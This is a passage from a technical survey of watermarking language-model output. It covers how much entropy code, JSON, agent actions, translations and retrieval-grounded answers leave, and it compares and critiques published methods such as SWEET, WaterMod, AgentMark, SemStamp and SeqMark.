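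With a rule that distorts the text, such as the green list, the software has to decide when not to apply it. Entropy alone is a poor guide. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with school maths problems. When a problem is near the limit of a model's ability, entropy may be high at a crucial digit, so an entropy threshold would allow the watermark to change that digit. This can turn a right answer into a wrong one while the text stays fluent and its perplexity barely changes.

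A small neural network, trained on the probabilities at the preceding, current and following steps, identified such tokens better than entropy did. Using the network gave a better balance between accuracy and detection, but watermarking still reduced accuracy. For answers in which one wrong token can ruin the result, an operator should use a distortion-free rule or no watermark.

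## Code and other fixed formats

Source code is hard to watermark because most of its tokens, like "np" in the earlier example, have no acceptable alternative. Code, JSON records and the actions of AI agents still leave the model some freedom, but only in a few places.

### Where a program leaves a choice

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems that researchers use to test coding models. One problem asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The tests call the function by name and pass it the list and then the threshold, so the model cannot change the function's name or the order of its inputs. Python's syntax requires a colon at the end of each "for" line and indentation below it.

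The model can still choose variable names, comments and the order of statements that don't depend on each other. It can also choose the algorithm, for example comparing every pair of numbers or sorting the list and comparing neighbours.

Choices such as variable names and algorithms carry less signal than their number suggests. The model can choose a variable name freely only the first time it writes it, because every later use has to match. It may choose an algorithm in a single token, since writing "sorted" largely determines the rest of the code. Le and colleagues argue that token-level watermarks underuse the entropy of the whole output, and their method, SeqMark, chooses among whole outputs instead.

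Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, found that names and literal values had higher average entropy than keywords, operators and delimiters on every benchmark they measured.

### The signal in a short function

Suppose a 60-token function consists of independent choices between two tokens, with these probabilities:

| Kind of step | Number | Likelier token | Entropy per step | Total entropy |
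|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost forced | 48 | 99.8% | 0.02 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Fairly predictable | 8 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Open | 4 | 50% | 1 bit | 4.0 bits |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a distortion-free watermark needs 6.6 bits of min-entropy. The function has only 5.4, although its entropy is 8.8 bits, or about 0.15 bits per token. The four open steps give 16 versions of the function that tie as the most likely, each with a probability of 2.4%. Each exceeds the 1% limit by 1.4 percentage points, so even the best possible watermark would miss 23% of marked functions.

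Practical rules do much worse. With Gumbel-Max, the function's average z-score is 0.6 if the detector scores all 60 tokens, while a 1% false-alarm rate requires about 2.3. If the detector scores only the 12 less predictable tokens, the average rises to 1.2. Reaching a z-score of 3 would take about 25 such functions when scoring every token and seven when scoring only the less predictable ones. Most code watermarks therefore try to identify the tokens worth scoring.

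### SWEET and the cost of its detector

Lee and colleagues published SWEET in 2024, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It applies the green-list bonus only at steps where the model's entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector ignores all other tokens, so the green count and the length in the z-score formula include only high-entropy tokens.

The detector has to recompute the entropy at every step to determine which tokens to count. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written, and the text contains only the ones it did write, so the detector needs the model. Gu and colleagues point out that detection therefore requires a lot of computation, and that a provider would have to share its model to let anyone else run the detector. The entropies also depend on the prompt, which a detector rarely has.

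A detector can use a smaller model in place of the original, but it then detects fewer watermarked programs. On HumanEval, SWEET's detector identified 78.9% of watermarked programs with the original 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder model and 61.5% with a 1-billion-parameter version. The comparison is rough because the programs in the second test carried an ordinary green-list watermark. EWD, another 2024 method, scores every token but gives more weight to those with high entropy. Its detection rate fell only from 78.0% to 74.5% with the smaller model.

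### Invisible Entropy's small predictor

Invisible Entropy, the method of Gu and colleagues, replaces the large model in the detector with a predictor of 130 million parameters. Predicting the exact entropy proved difficult, so the predictor only decides whether the next token's entropy will be above or below a threshold:

1. The software converts the tokens so far back into text and splits that text into the tokens of a small embedding model. The same design can therefore work with different language models.
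2. The embedding model summarises the most recent text as a list of numbers.
3. A small neural network uses those numbers to classify the next step as high or low entropy.
4. The embedder adds the green-list bonus only at steps classified as high, and the detector uses the same predictor to decide which tokens to count.

The embedder and detector share an entropy predictor, so they can agree on which tokens to use even where its estimates are wrong. Detection was better when both used the predictor than when only the detector did.

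The method also sets a separate threshold for each sample. It starts with a high threshold, which marks few tokens, and lowers it in steps of 0.3. It stops when marking more tokens yields fewer green ones. Gu and colleagues argue that this search does not affect the false-alarm rate, but their argument covers only a threshold fixed in advance. Choosing a threshold after looking at the green tokens could raise the rate, so an operator should test the whole procedure on human-written code.

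The table gives their results for StarCoder on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves on its first attempt. The detection rates are measured at a false-alarm rate of just under 5%.

| Method | Size of detector's model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval detected | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
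| Green list | None | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| EWD | 15.5 billion | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| SWEET | 15.5 billion | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| Invisible Entropy | 130 million | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

Invisible Entropy detected almost as many programs as SWEET with less than 1% of the parameters. It still lowered the pass rate by 4 points on HumanEval and nearly 8 on MBPP, although Gu and colleagues had trained the predictor on MBPP. The plain green list was easiest to detect on MBPP, but it reduced the model's correct solutions by more than a third.

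The six keyless detectors that Gu and colleagues tried caught only between 3% and 17% of the generated programs.

StarCoder dates from 2023 and solved only a third of the HumanEval problems. A stronger model may put more probability on its top choice for each token, which would leave less entropy for a watermark.

### WaterMod and the rival with no signal

A random green list can exclude the one token a program needs. *WaterMod* reduces this risk by ranking the vocabulary by probability at each step and putting odd-ranked tokens in one group and even-ranked tokens in the other, so the two most likely tokens are always in different groups. The key decides which group gets the bonus, but the more predictable the step, the more the rule favours the group with the most likely token.

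The researchers tested six rules with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python problems with about 100 tests each. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Rule | Pass@1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSH | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| WaterMod | 36.8% | 82.7% |
| Green list | 29.9% | 72.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 27.8% | 66.9% |
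| EXP-Edit | 22.8% | 34.4% |
| ITS-Edit | 20.1% | 27.4% |

LSH, which puts tokens with similar meanings on the same list, had the best pass rate. But the detector scored its marked programs above human ones in fewer than a third of comparisons, so it found no usable watermark. A pass rate is therefore of little use without the detection rate for the same programs.

WaterMod's own AUROC may also be misleading. The group without the most likely token gets the bonus with probability (H/H_max)^1.2, where H is the entropy of the step and H_max is the highest possible entropy. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, H_max is 17.2 bits, so even when two tokens are equally likely (H = 1 bit), the probability is only about 3%.

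The most likely token is therefore almost always green in code, so the same model's unwatermarked output would also be almost entirely green if it always chose that token. The AUROC compares marked programs only with human ones, so it may mainly measure how well the detector recognises text that the model can easily predict. If so, a programmer who writes conventional code could trigger a false alarm. The detector also needs access to the model to recompute the ranks.

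The test's settings also make it hard to judge the other rules. Every method picked the most likely token at each step, whereas SynthID-Text and other distortion-free rules rely on random sampling. The researchers did not report a pass rate without a watermark, so we can't tell how much each method lowered it. With a 16-bit payload and a stronger bonus, WaterMod's pass rate fell to 26.2%.

### When the comments disappear

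A chatbot often surrounds its code with comments and an explanation, which a programmer can delete without changing what the program does. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a mismatch between generated code and the code people actually use. The two can differ greatly in entropy, and deleting the comments and explanation also removes any watermark that depends on them.

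They measured detection on HumanEval answers before and after removing the natural language:

| Method | Full answer | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Green list | 24.4% | 17.1% |

Most of the signal that SWEET and EWD found was therefore in the prose. Lin and colleagues used the same z-score threshold for every method but did not report the false-alarm rates for this test, so the differences between methods are only approximate.

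Code Acrostic uses existing code, rather than the model's output, to find where the choice of token is relatively free. It counts which tokens follow each token in a large collection of code. Many different tokens can follow "=", for example, while "range" nearly always precedes an opening bracket. The method puts tokens with unpredictable successors on a secret cue list. The software adds the green-list bonus only after a cue, and the detector scores only the tokens that follow cues. The detector therefore needs the key and the list but not the model.

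The cue list is a crude guide to entropy because it is based on only one preceding token. It does not distinguish a variable name after "=" that is a new choice from one that has to match an earlier line.

The model solved 51.2% of the problems with Code Acrostic and 53.0% without a watermark, a difference of three problems out of 164. With each of the other three methods, it solved two or three more problems than without one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

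### Using the grammar of the language

Yu and colleagues give the green-list bonus only to tokens that the programming language's grammar allows next. Names and literal values get twice the bonus of keywords and operators, and the detector gives them twice the weight. The detector needs no language model because it looks up each token's type in a list.

This rule never makes invalid tokens more likely, but it does not block them as a grammar mask would. It also cannot detect grammatical code that does the wrong thing, such as adding 1 where the program should subtract 1.

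Yu and colleagues compared seven watermarking methods in Python, Java and Go at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They varied the strength of each watermark and averaged a detection score over the range of pass rates that all seven methods reached. Their method came first in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and decoding method in the main tests, though sometimes by a small margin. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, it scored 0.811 with random sampling, compared with 0.745 for the green list. With beam search, which looks for the most likely whole output, it scored 0.847 and the green list scored 0.832.

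The average also obscures part of the drop in pass rate. In one comparison, pass rates ranged from 39.6% down to 13.4%, so the score includes detection of programs that mostly fail their tests. Deleting comments lowered the method's score in that comparison from 0.869 to 0.736.

### JSON and other schemas

Many applications ask a model for JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A schema lists the fields and the values each may take. If a grammar mask enforces the schema, only fields with more than one allowed value can carry a signal.

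*Constrained Decoding* (2026) uses a schema with two fields, "reason" and "answer", and shows how a developer can limit the answer to allowed values. Suppose the reason is 60 tokens long at 0.3 bits per token, and the answer is one of four letters, with 97% of the probability on one letter and 1% on each of the others.

| Part of the output | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Brackets, quotation marks and field names | 0 bits |
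| Reason | 18 bits |
| Answer | 0.24 bits |

The reason holds almost all the entropy. If the application saves only the answer, no usable watermark remains.

Forced tokens are easier to handle in JSON than in ordinary code, because a detector with the schema can identify the tokens the mask forced without running the model. If the example contains 30 forced tokens, excluding them from the score raises the z-score by 22%.

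Even a field without a fixed list of values may have only one correct value. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models extract data from documents, with different scoring rules for different fields. An agreement's identification number has to match exactly, while an amount may differ slightly because of rounding. For a borrower's name, "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" both count as correct. A watermark could safely encode at most 1 bit in the choice between those two names, but it could not change the identification number.

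The layout of a JSON record can also carry hidden signal. Field order doesn't matter in JSON, so five fields could appear in any of 120 orders, enough to carry up to 6.9 bits. But the software that receives the record may reorder the fields or change the spacing when it saves them.

### Putting the signal in an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Each call usually names a tool and supplies its inputs in a fixed format. The agent can word a search query in several ways but must give a flight number exactly. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* notes the further difficulty that a detector may have access only to the actions, not the text behind them.

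*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several methods that mark the choice of action instead.

One of them comes from Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*. At every step, the agent's model gives a probability for each available action, and the software uses the key and the message to choose among them. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a ticket, and the model gives these probabilities: search 40%, book 25%, pay 15%, check in 12% and modify 8%. The software then does the following:

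1. It forms five groups, containing the likeliest action, the two likeliest, and so on up to all five.
2. It gives each group a probability equal to its size times the gap between its least likely action and the next action down. The group of two gets 2 × (25% − 15%) = 20%. The five groups get 15%, 20%, 9%, 16% and 40%.
3. It uses the key to pick a group at random with these probabilities.
4. Within the group, all actions are equally likely, and the next bits of the scrambled message determine which one the agent takes. A group of two carries 1 bit, and a group of four carries 2.

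Averaged over keys, every action keeps its original probability. For example, "Search" belongs to all five groups, and its shares add up to its original 15% + 10% + 3% + 4% + 8% = 40%. This step carries 1.6 bits on average, out of an entropy of 2.1 bits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and ToolBench, which uses real online services. The table compares the method with a green-list rule for actions.

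| Test | Success, unmarked | Green list | AgentMark | Bits per step | Bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 1.19 | 25.5 |
| ALFWorld, different mix of tasks | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% | 0.49 | 4.9 |

The green-list rule did the most harm on the standard household tasks, where successful runs took about 20 steps and small shifts in probability could add up. Asking the model for probabilities did not seem to lower the success rate, since an ordinary agent that chose its actions directly succeeded on 83.1% of those tasks.

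An 8-bit payload at a false-alarm rate of 1% needs at least 14.6 bits. An average household task supplies enough, but reaching that total on ToolBench would take about three tasks from the same agent. With a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ToolBench tasks carried only 2.1 bits each.

The verifier also needs a log, including the probabilities at each step and the agent's exact observations. When Huang and colleagues reworded the observations without changing their meaning, the verifier recovered the right bits at only 17% of marked steps.

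Marked logs can also help an attacker forge the watermark. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who collects these logs and learns which actions the watermark favours in each situation. They tested a rule that derives its random values from the step number and recent actions, as AgentMark does. After seeing 200 logs, the attacker could make 17 of 50 unmarked logs pass as the owner's. Adding a fresh session number to the key's inputs reduced the number to one. Their own watermark changes the action probabilities within a set limit and leaves search queries unmarked.

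### Setting the strength by risk

Some agents also interpret images, and a small change of wording in their output can turn a correct description into a false one. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, vary the green-list bonus from token to token to reduce this risk. Their rule sets the bonus to

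min(2, g / (2λ(c + ε)))

where g is the entropy of the step on a scale from 0 to 1, and c estimates how closely the likely tokens relate to the image and the text so far. The operator sets λ, and a higher value weakens the watermark. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The bonus is therefore largest where the model has many options and none seems important to the content.

On 1,000 image descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rule used an average bonus of about 0.8, 59% lower than a constant bonus of 2. It raised perplexity by 0.17 instead of 0.36, but AUROC fell from 99.2% to 95.5%. A constant bonus of about 0.8 had an AUROC of 85.5%, but raised perplexity less than half as much as the rule did.

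The rule shows little advantage when the comparison is between settings with similar detection:

| Other rule | AUROC | Rise in perplexity | Risk-based rule, AUROC | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus of 2 | 99.2% | 0.363 | 99.1% | 0.352 |
| Bonus based on relevance only | 98.8% | 0.322 | 98.5% | 0.294 |
| Bonus based on entropy only | 90.7% | 0.099 | 89.9% | 0.096 |
| Constant bonus of 0.8 | 85.5% | 0.068 | 83.8% | 0.061 |

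In every row, the risk-based rule has a slightly smaller effect on perplexity and slightly worse detection. Perplexity might not reflect a wrong object or colour, so the rule could protect accuracy better than the perplexity figures indicate. Samaraweera and Shekhar did not test that, or measure the agent's actions or its success at tasks.

Their calibration test applies to any detector. They set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 unmarked texts, then measured the actual rate on another 800. The actual rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6% over 20 repetitions with different splits.

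### A function, a file and a repository

Current evidence does not show that a watermark can be reliably detected in a single function without comments. The best method in Lin and colleagues' test detected about a third of such programs, and the 60-token example has too little entropy for even an ideal watermark to be detected every time. European Commission guidelines exempt source code from the marking duty, so a provider has little reason to risk breaking a function with a green-list bonus. A distortion-free rule avoids that risk on average, although ArcMark's results on programming problems were mixed.

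A whole file may hold enough signal for detection. By the earlier estimate, 25 short functions, or about 1,500 tokens, would give an average z-score of 3 if one model wrote them all and nobody edited them. But code repeats many short phrases, so a detector that rightly ignores repeated contexts would need a longer file. The HumanEval and MBPP experiments used short programs, so they do not show how well detection works on whole files.

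A repository has far more code, but usually from several authors. If a share f of its n functions comes from the marked model and each resembles the example, the average z-score is about 0.6 × f × √n. This is 9.5 for 1,000 functions if half come from the model, but only 0.6 for 100 functions if a tenth do. Testing each file separately would help locate the generated code, but testing 100 unmarked files at a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce one false alarm on average.

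If a coding agent wrote the repository, its log can also carry a watermark. Rahaman and colleagues describe TrajMark, which encodes the owner's identity in the agent's choices about which files to read. This watermark can identify the agent that produced a log, but it does not remain in the code.

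## Translation and summarisation: choosing among whole sentences

A translator has little choice over most individual words but can often phrase the whole sentence in several ways. The German sentence "Es nervt, wenn Landkarten nicht aktuell sind" can become "It is annoying when geographical maps are not up-to-date" or "It annoys me when maps are not up-to-date". To embed a watermark, software can generate several complete candidate sentences, use the key to favour some of them, and output a favoured one.

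### An early version at Google

In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) used this idea to keep Google's translations out of the training data Google collected from the web. For each sentence, the system produced 100 candidate translations and hashed each one into a string of bits. It then picked a candidate with many 1s, unless the translation model scored that candidate much worse than its top candidate. The detector hashed every sentence in a document and tested whether 1s were more common than expected by chance.

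At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector recognised 85% of the marked French text, and marking lowered the BLEU score by 0.2 points. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, the detector recognised more than 90% with the same drop in BLEU. These rates apply to whole documents, which averaged 30 sentences in French. The main weakness is that changing one word scrambles all of a sentence's bits. Hashing runs of three to five words instead limits the damage, but it lowered the French detection rate to 77%.

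### Regions of meaning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, wanted a watermark that survives rewording. They used an encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The method works as follows:

1. Three secret random planes cut the space of embeddings into eight regions.
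2. The region of the previous sentence determines which two of the eight regions are valid for the next one.
3. The model writes candidate sentences until one falls in a valid region, far enough from the boundary that rewording is unlikely to move it out. After a fixed number of failures, the software keeps the last candidate.
4. The detector counts how many sentences lie in valid regions.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SemStamp caught 33.9% of 200-token news texts that GPT-3.5 had reworded, and the green-list rule caught 17.4%. *k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random planes with eight clusters of similar sentences, which raised the share caught to 55.5%. Both methods are slow. On text about books, SemStamp generated 20.9 sentences for each one it kept, and k-SemStamp generated 13.3.

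### Why good translations end up in one region

Good translations of the same sentence mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall in the same region. Le and colleagues call this region collapse. With two valid regions out of eight, that shared region is blocked three times out of four. The software then either returns an unmarked translation or accepts one whose meaning is different enough to fall in a valid region. If the shared region is valid, every good translation passes, including one by a human translator, so passing is weak evidence of a watermark.

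k-SemStamp makes the problem worse because its clusters keep similar sentences together on purpose. Le and colleagues measured how evenly the candidate translations were spread by computing the entropy of their regions, which is zero if all of them share one region. The two older methods scored 0.19 and 0.25, while their own method, SeqMark, scored 0.81.

Uneven regions also distort the output. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *PMark* that a simplified SemStamp, without the boundary rule, is distortion-free only if the model gives every region the same total probability. Suppose one region has 90% of the probability and the other has 10%, and the key is equally likely to make either one valid. Sentences from the smaller region then appear half of the time, five times as often as without the watermark. If that region contains the mistranslations, the error rate rises from 10% to 50%.

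*Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) argues that this problem also arises in ordinary text, where regions fixed in advance can exclude much of the probability of plausible continuations.

### How SeqMark separates similar sentences

SeqMark keeps SemStamp's regions but measures each sentence relative to the other candidates:

1. The model generates 50 candidate translations, and the software averages their embeddings.
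2. The key supplies the random planes and, together with the previous sentence, the valid regions.
3. The model writes a new translation. The software subtracts the average from its embedding and finds the region of the result.
4. If the region is valid, the software outputs the translation. If not, the model tries again, up to a limit.

The subtraction removes what the candidates have in common, which is mostly the meaning of the source sentence. It leaves how each candidate differs from the rest, for example by saying "It annoys me" instead of "It is annoying".

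The effect depends on the angle θ between two embeddings. A random plane through the origin leaves them on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180°, so d planes put them in the same region with probability (1 − θ/180°)^d. With three planes, which make eight regions, two translations at an angle of 18° fall in the same region 73% of the time. If the angle after subtraction is 90°, this drops to 12.5%.

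Le and colleagues also give a proof that subtraction improves detection, but it relies on an approximation that fails in practice. The approximation estimates the probability that at least one candidate lies in a valid region, but it gives a negative number when there are ten candidates and a quarter of the regions are valid. The support for SeqMark therefore comes from the geometry and the experiments.

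Subtracting the average makes the regions more equal but does not guarantee an even split, so SeqMark is not distortion-free. PMark does guarantee one. It ranks the candidates by their similarity to a random direction, divides them at the median, and uses a key bit to choose the upper or lower half. It repeats this for several directions, then picks one of the remaining candidates at random. Averaged over keys, each of the N candidates has a 1/N chance of being picked, so the result is equivalent to drawing one sentence from the model. Huo and colleagues tested PMark on continuations of news-like web text and book summaries, so its performance on translation is unknown.

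### The computing cost

For a 25-token translation, SeqMark generates 50 candidates, or 1,250 tokens, before choosing one. The detector must regenerate the same candidates to recover their average, so it needs the model, the source sentence and the original random draws. Detection improved little beyond 20 candidates, and SeqMark ran about as fast as SemStamp with 10 to 20 candidates.

Le and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the average embedding from the prompt. This version, Fast-SeqMark, does not need the language model for detection. In a smaller translation test, it lowered F1 (explained below) from 80.2 to 71.4.

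### Results for single outputs

Le and colleagues ran three main tests:

- Translation: ALMA-7B translated 3,000 German sentences from WMT19, a translation competition, into English. COMET, a neural network that scores translations, measured quality.
- Summarisation: Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles from the XSum dataset. ROUGE-L measured their overlap with human summaries.
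- Code: CodeLlama-7B solved 500 MBPP problems, and SeqMark treated each program as one sentence.

They reported detection as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are watermarked) and recall (the share of watermarked texts that are flagged). The table also gives the share of human texts flagged, calculated from precision and recall assuming each test used equal numbers of watermarked and human texts.

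| Task | Method | Marked texts caught | Human texts flagged | F1 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Green list | 36.6% | 27% | 45.7 | 87.4 |
| Translation | SemStamp | 73.7% | 50% | 65.9 | 87.4 |
| Translation | k-SemStamp | 33.0% | 19% | 43.4 | 87.5 |
| Translation | SeqMark | 77.3% | 23% | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Summaries | Green list | 30.1% | 5% | 44.9 | 20.1 |
| Summaries | SemStamp | 52.8% | 22% | 60.4 | 20.0 |
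| Summaries | k-SemStamp | 22.0% | 19% | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Summaries | SeqMark | 100% | 23% | 89.7 | 21.6 |
| Code | Green list | 31.0% | 4% | 45.7 | 15.0% |
| Code | SWEET, which marks only high-entropy tokens | 62.3% | 16% | 70.2 | 33.2% |
| Code | SemStamp | 71.8% | 36% | 69.2 | 34.2% |
| Code | SeqMark | 86.0% | 27% | 80.7 | 33.6% |

Without a watermark, translations scored 87.4 on COMET, summaries scored 20.5, and 33.8% of the programming problems were solved. SeqMark therefore lowered the translation score by 0.3 points and the number of problems solved by about one. An average score can hide small changes of meaning, such as in the translation "It annoys me", which adds a speaker whom the German sentence does not mention.

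The F1 scores make single-sentence detection look better than it is. A detector that flags every text has an F1 of 66.7, which is higher than the scores of both SemStamp and the green list on translation. SeqMark scores higher still, but it flags about a quarter of human texts, because about that share of human writing falls in the valid regions. That makes it too unreliable for a teacher or publisher to use on one sentence.

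The methods also operate at different false-alarm rates, which makes F1 a poor way to rank them. On summaries, the green list caught 30% of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. SeqMark's test classifies a single sentence only as valid or invalid, so to bring its false-alarm rate down to 5%, the detector would have to ignore most valid sentences at random, and it would then catch about 22% of marked texts. Making fewer regions valid would be better, but only if the model can produce enough good summaries for some to fall in those regions. On translation, SeqMark is clearly better than the green list because it catches more marked texts and raises fewer false alarms.

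### Results for several sentences

Testing several sentences together solves the false-alarm problem for SeqMark. When Le and colleagues grouped the outputs in sets of 30 and held the false-alarm rate at 1%, SeqMark detected every marked set of translations, SemStamp detected 63% and the green list detected 25%. For summaries, the detection rates were 100%, 76% and 26%, respectively.

The last figure is probably too low. At the single-summary rates in the table, a marked set would contain about nine flagged summaries and a human set would contain one or two. Counting flagged summaries alone would catch about 90% of marked sets.

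SeqMark also caught all 100 marked translations of passages with eight to ten sentences. SemStamp caught 30%, the green list 11%, and k-SemStamp 1%, which is no better than chance. At SeqMark's single-sentence rate of 77%, about one in eight passages of nine sentences should have escaped detection. None did, perhaps because the model used (Gemma-2-4B) or the longer texts offered more choice than the WMT19 sentences.

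### Does a sentence have more entropy than its tokens?

SeqMark's advantage must come from how it uses the available entropy. Le and colleagues attribute the advantage to token-level entropy understating the entropy of the whole output, but by the chain rule the two agree on average. Grouping sentences by meaning cannot add entropy either, because it counts several sentences as one outcome.

Suppose a 20-token translation contains 15 forced tokens and five choices between two equally likely tokens. The model can then produce 32 equally likely translations, which gives 5 bits of entropy. The table compares three distortion-free ways of using those bits at a false-alarm rate of 25%, close to SeqMark's.

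| Rule | Marked translations caught |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-Max, scoring all 20 tokens | 45% |
| Gumbel-Max, scoring only the five open tokens | 66% |
| Choosing from a keyed quarter of the 32 translations | 100% |

The token-level detector adds up many noisy scores, while the sentence-level rule makes one decision from all five choices together. Le and colleagues' explanation does apply to methods with an entropy threshold. If 20 tokens have 0.25 bits of entropy each and the threshold is above 0.25 bits, SWEET marks none of them, although the sentence has 5 bits in total.

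Marking two tokens at a time shows the same effect in a real model. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies existing distortion-free rules to pairs of neighbouring tokens. If the expected score of a step is proportional to its entropy h, then T separate tokens give a z-score proportional to Th/√T. Dividing the same text into T/2 pairs, each with entropy 2h, leaves the total entropy at Th but gives Th/√(T/2), which is √2 times as large. On continuations of web text by Llama-3.2-3B, pairing raised SynthID-Text's detection rate from 50.3% to 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

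Choosing among finished candidates can also help without dividing meaning into regions. *WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) generates one unmarked and four green-list versions of each stretch of text, each marked version with a different random seed. It keeps the one that best balances green tokens with similarity to the unmarked version. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score across ten tasks from 17.6 to 21.5, with about 95% of marked texts detected in both cases. SeqMark can also reject a candidate and try again, while the ordinary green-list method makes only one attempt.

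### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Le and colleagues' comparison cannot show which of these effects matters most. They tuned the temperature separately for each method, so some methods may have had more entropy available. They also left out distortion-free rules such as Gumbel-Max and SynthID-Text.

A fairer experiment would use one model, one set of prompts and one temperature, and would report the entropy of the outputs. It would compare these rules at the same false-alarm rate and with similar translation quality:

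- Gumbel-Max, scoring every token
- Gumbel-Max, scoring only the open tokens
- the best of several green-list translations, with as many attempts as SeqMark
- a keyed hash of the exact sentence, which accepts a quarter of all sentences
- SeqMark

If SeqMark still beat Gumbel-Max at equal entropy, the amount of entropy could not explain its advantage. If the best of several green-list translations did as well as SeqMark, the extra attempts would explain most of the advantage.

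Comparing SeqMark with the hash would show whether meaning matters at all. Like Google's method of 2011, the hash treats similar sentences as unrelated, so it cannot suffer from region collapse. Its watermark would not survive rewording, but SeqMark's may not either, since SeqMark is designed to separate similar sentences. Le and colleagues measured how much rewording lowered translation quality but not whether the watermark survived. If the hash detected unedited translations as well as SeqMark does, a provider could drop the encoder and the 50 candidates, and the detector would need only the key and the text.

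## Answers grounded in retrieved documents

A translation must keep its source's meaning, but almost any of its words can change. When a chatbot answers from a supplied document, some of the words are fixed too. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them.

Suppose a passage says that a meeting is on May 12. The model's answer must give the number as 12, but it can call the event a "meeting" or a "session", and that choice can carry signal.

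A model can still split its probability between tokens when only one is right. If the passage also mentions May 21, the model may give the correct "12" a probability of 95% and "21" a probability of 5%. That step has 0.29 bits of entropy, but a watermark can use that entropy only by letting the key determine when the answer is wrong. A distortion-free rule keeps the average error rate at 5%. The green-list rule raises it to 9.7% with a bonus of 2, and to about 25% with a bonus of 5.

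### How much signal the document leaves

A supplied document makes many of the model's next words easier to predict. On average, a word becomes more probable when it appears in the supplied text, according to *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that some tokens become almost perfectly predictable as a model receives more of a text.

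An answer that copies a retrieved document exactly leaves the least room for hidden signal. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) measured how surprising a passage was to OLMo-2-7B, with and without an earlier copy in the prompt that was split into different tokens. The earlier copy cut the average surprise from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.09. At that rate, a quotation needs more than 75 tokens to reach the 6.6 bits that a watermark requires at a 1% false-alarm rate.

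A model has more freedom when it answers in its own words. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from short passages, and the unmarked answers had an average perplexity of 1.45, or 0.54 bits per token. That figure is an upper limit on the answers' entropy, because no model can predict a text better on average than the probabilities that generated it. A 300-token answer, the longest allowed, would therefore have at most about 160 bits of entropy, and a 12-token answer at most about 6.4, which is already too few.

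No published experiment seems to compare detection rates for answers to the same questions with and without a document. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with tests on watermarked medical text from Meditron-7B. At a threshold that allowed no false alarms, the detector caught 99.5% of green-list answers to questions that came without a source, but only 56.5% of green-list summaries of a supplied text. For SWEET, the rates were 100% and 82%. The summaries were also less than half as long as the answers, so the source may explain only part of the difference.

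### Factual accuracy with and without a watermark

Ye and colleagues tested whether a watermark makes grounded answers less accurate. They took Wikipedia passages that each contained at least three facts of one kind, and asked for one or more of those facts. Each condition used 1,000 questions, 250 for each kind of fact:

- numbers, such as "78 mg/dL"
- identifiers, such as the name of a court case
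- dates and times
- descriptions, such as "relatively minor"

For every question, the model wrote one answer with a watermark and one without, using the same prompt and sampling settings. An answer counted as wrong if it omitted a requested fact, changed one or contradicted the passage. The researchers graded numbers, dates and identifiers with matching rules and graded descriptions by annotation. They manually checked samples of both. They defined the loss as the share of answers that went from right to wrong with the watermark, minus the share that went from wrong to right.

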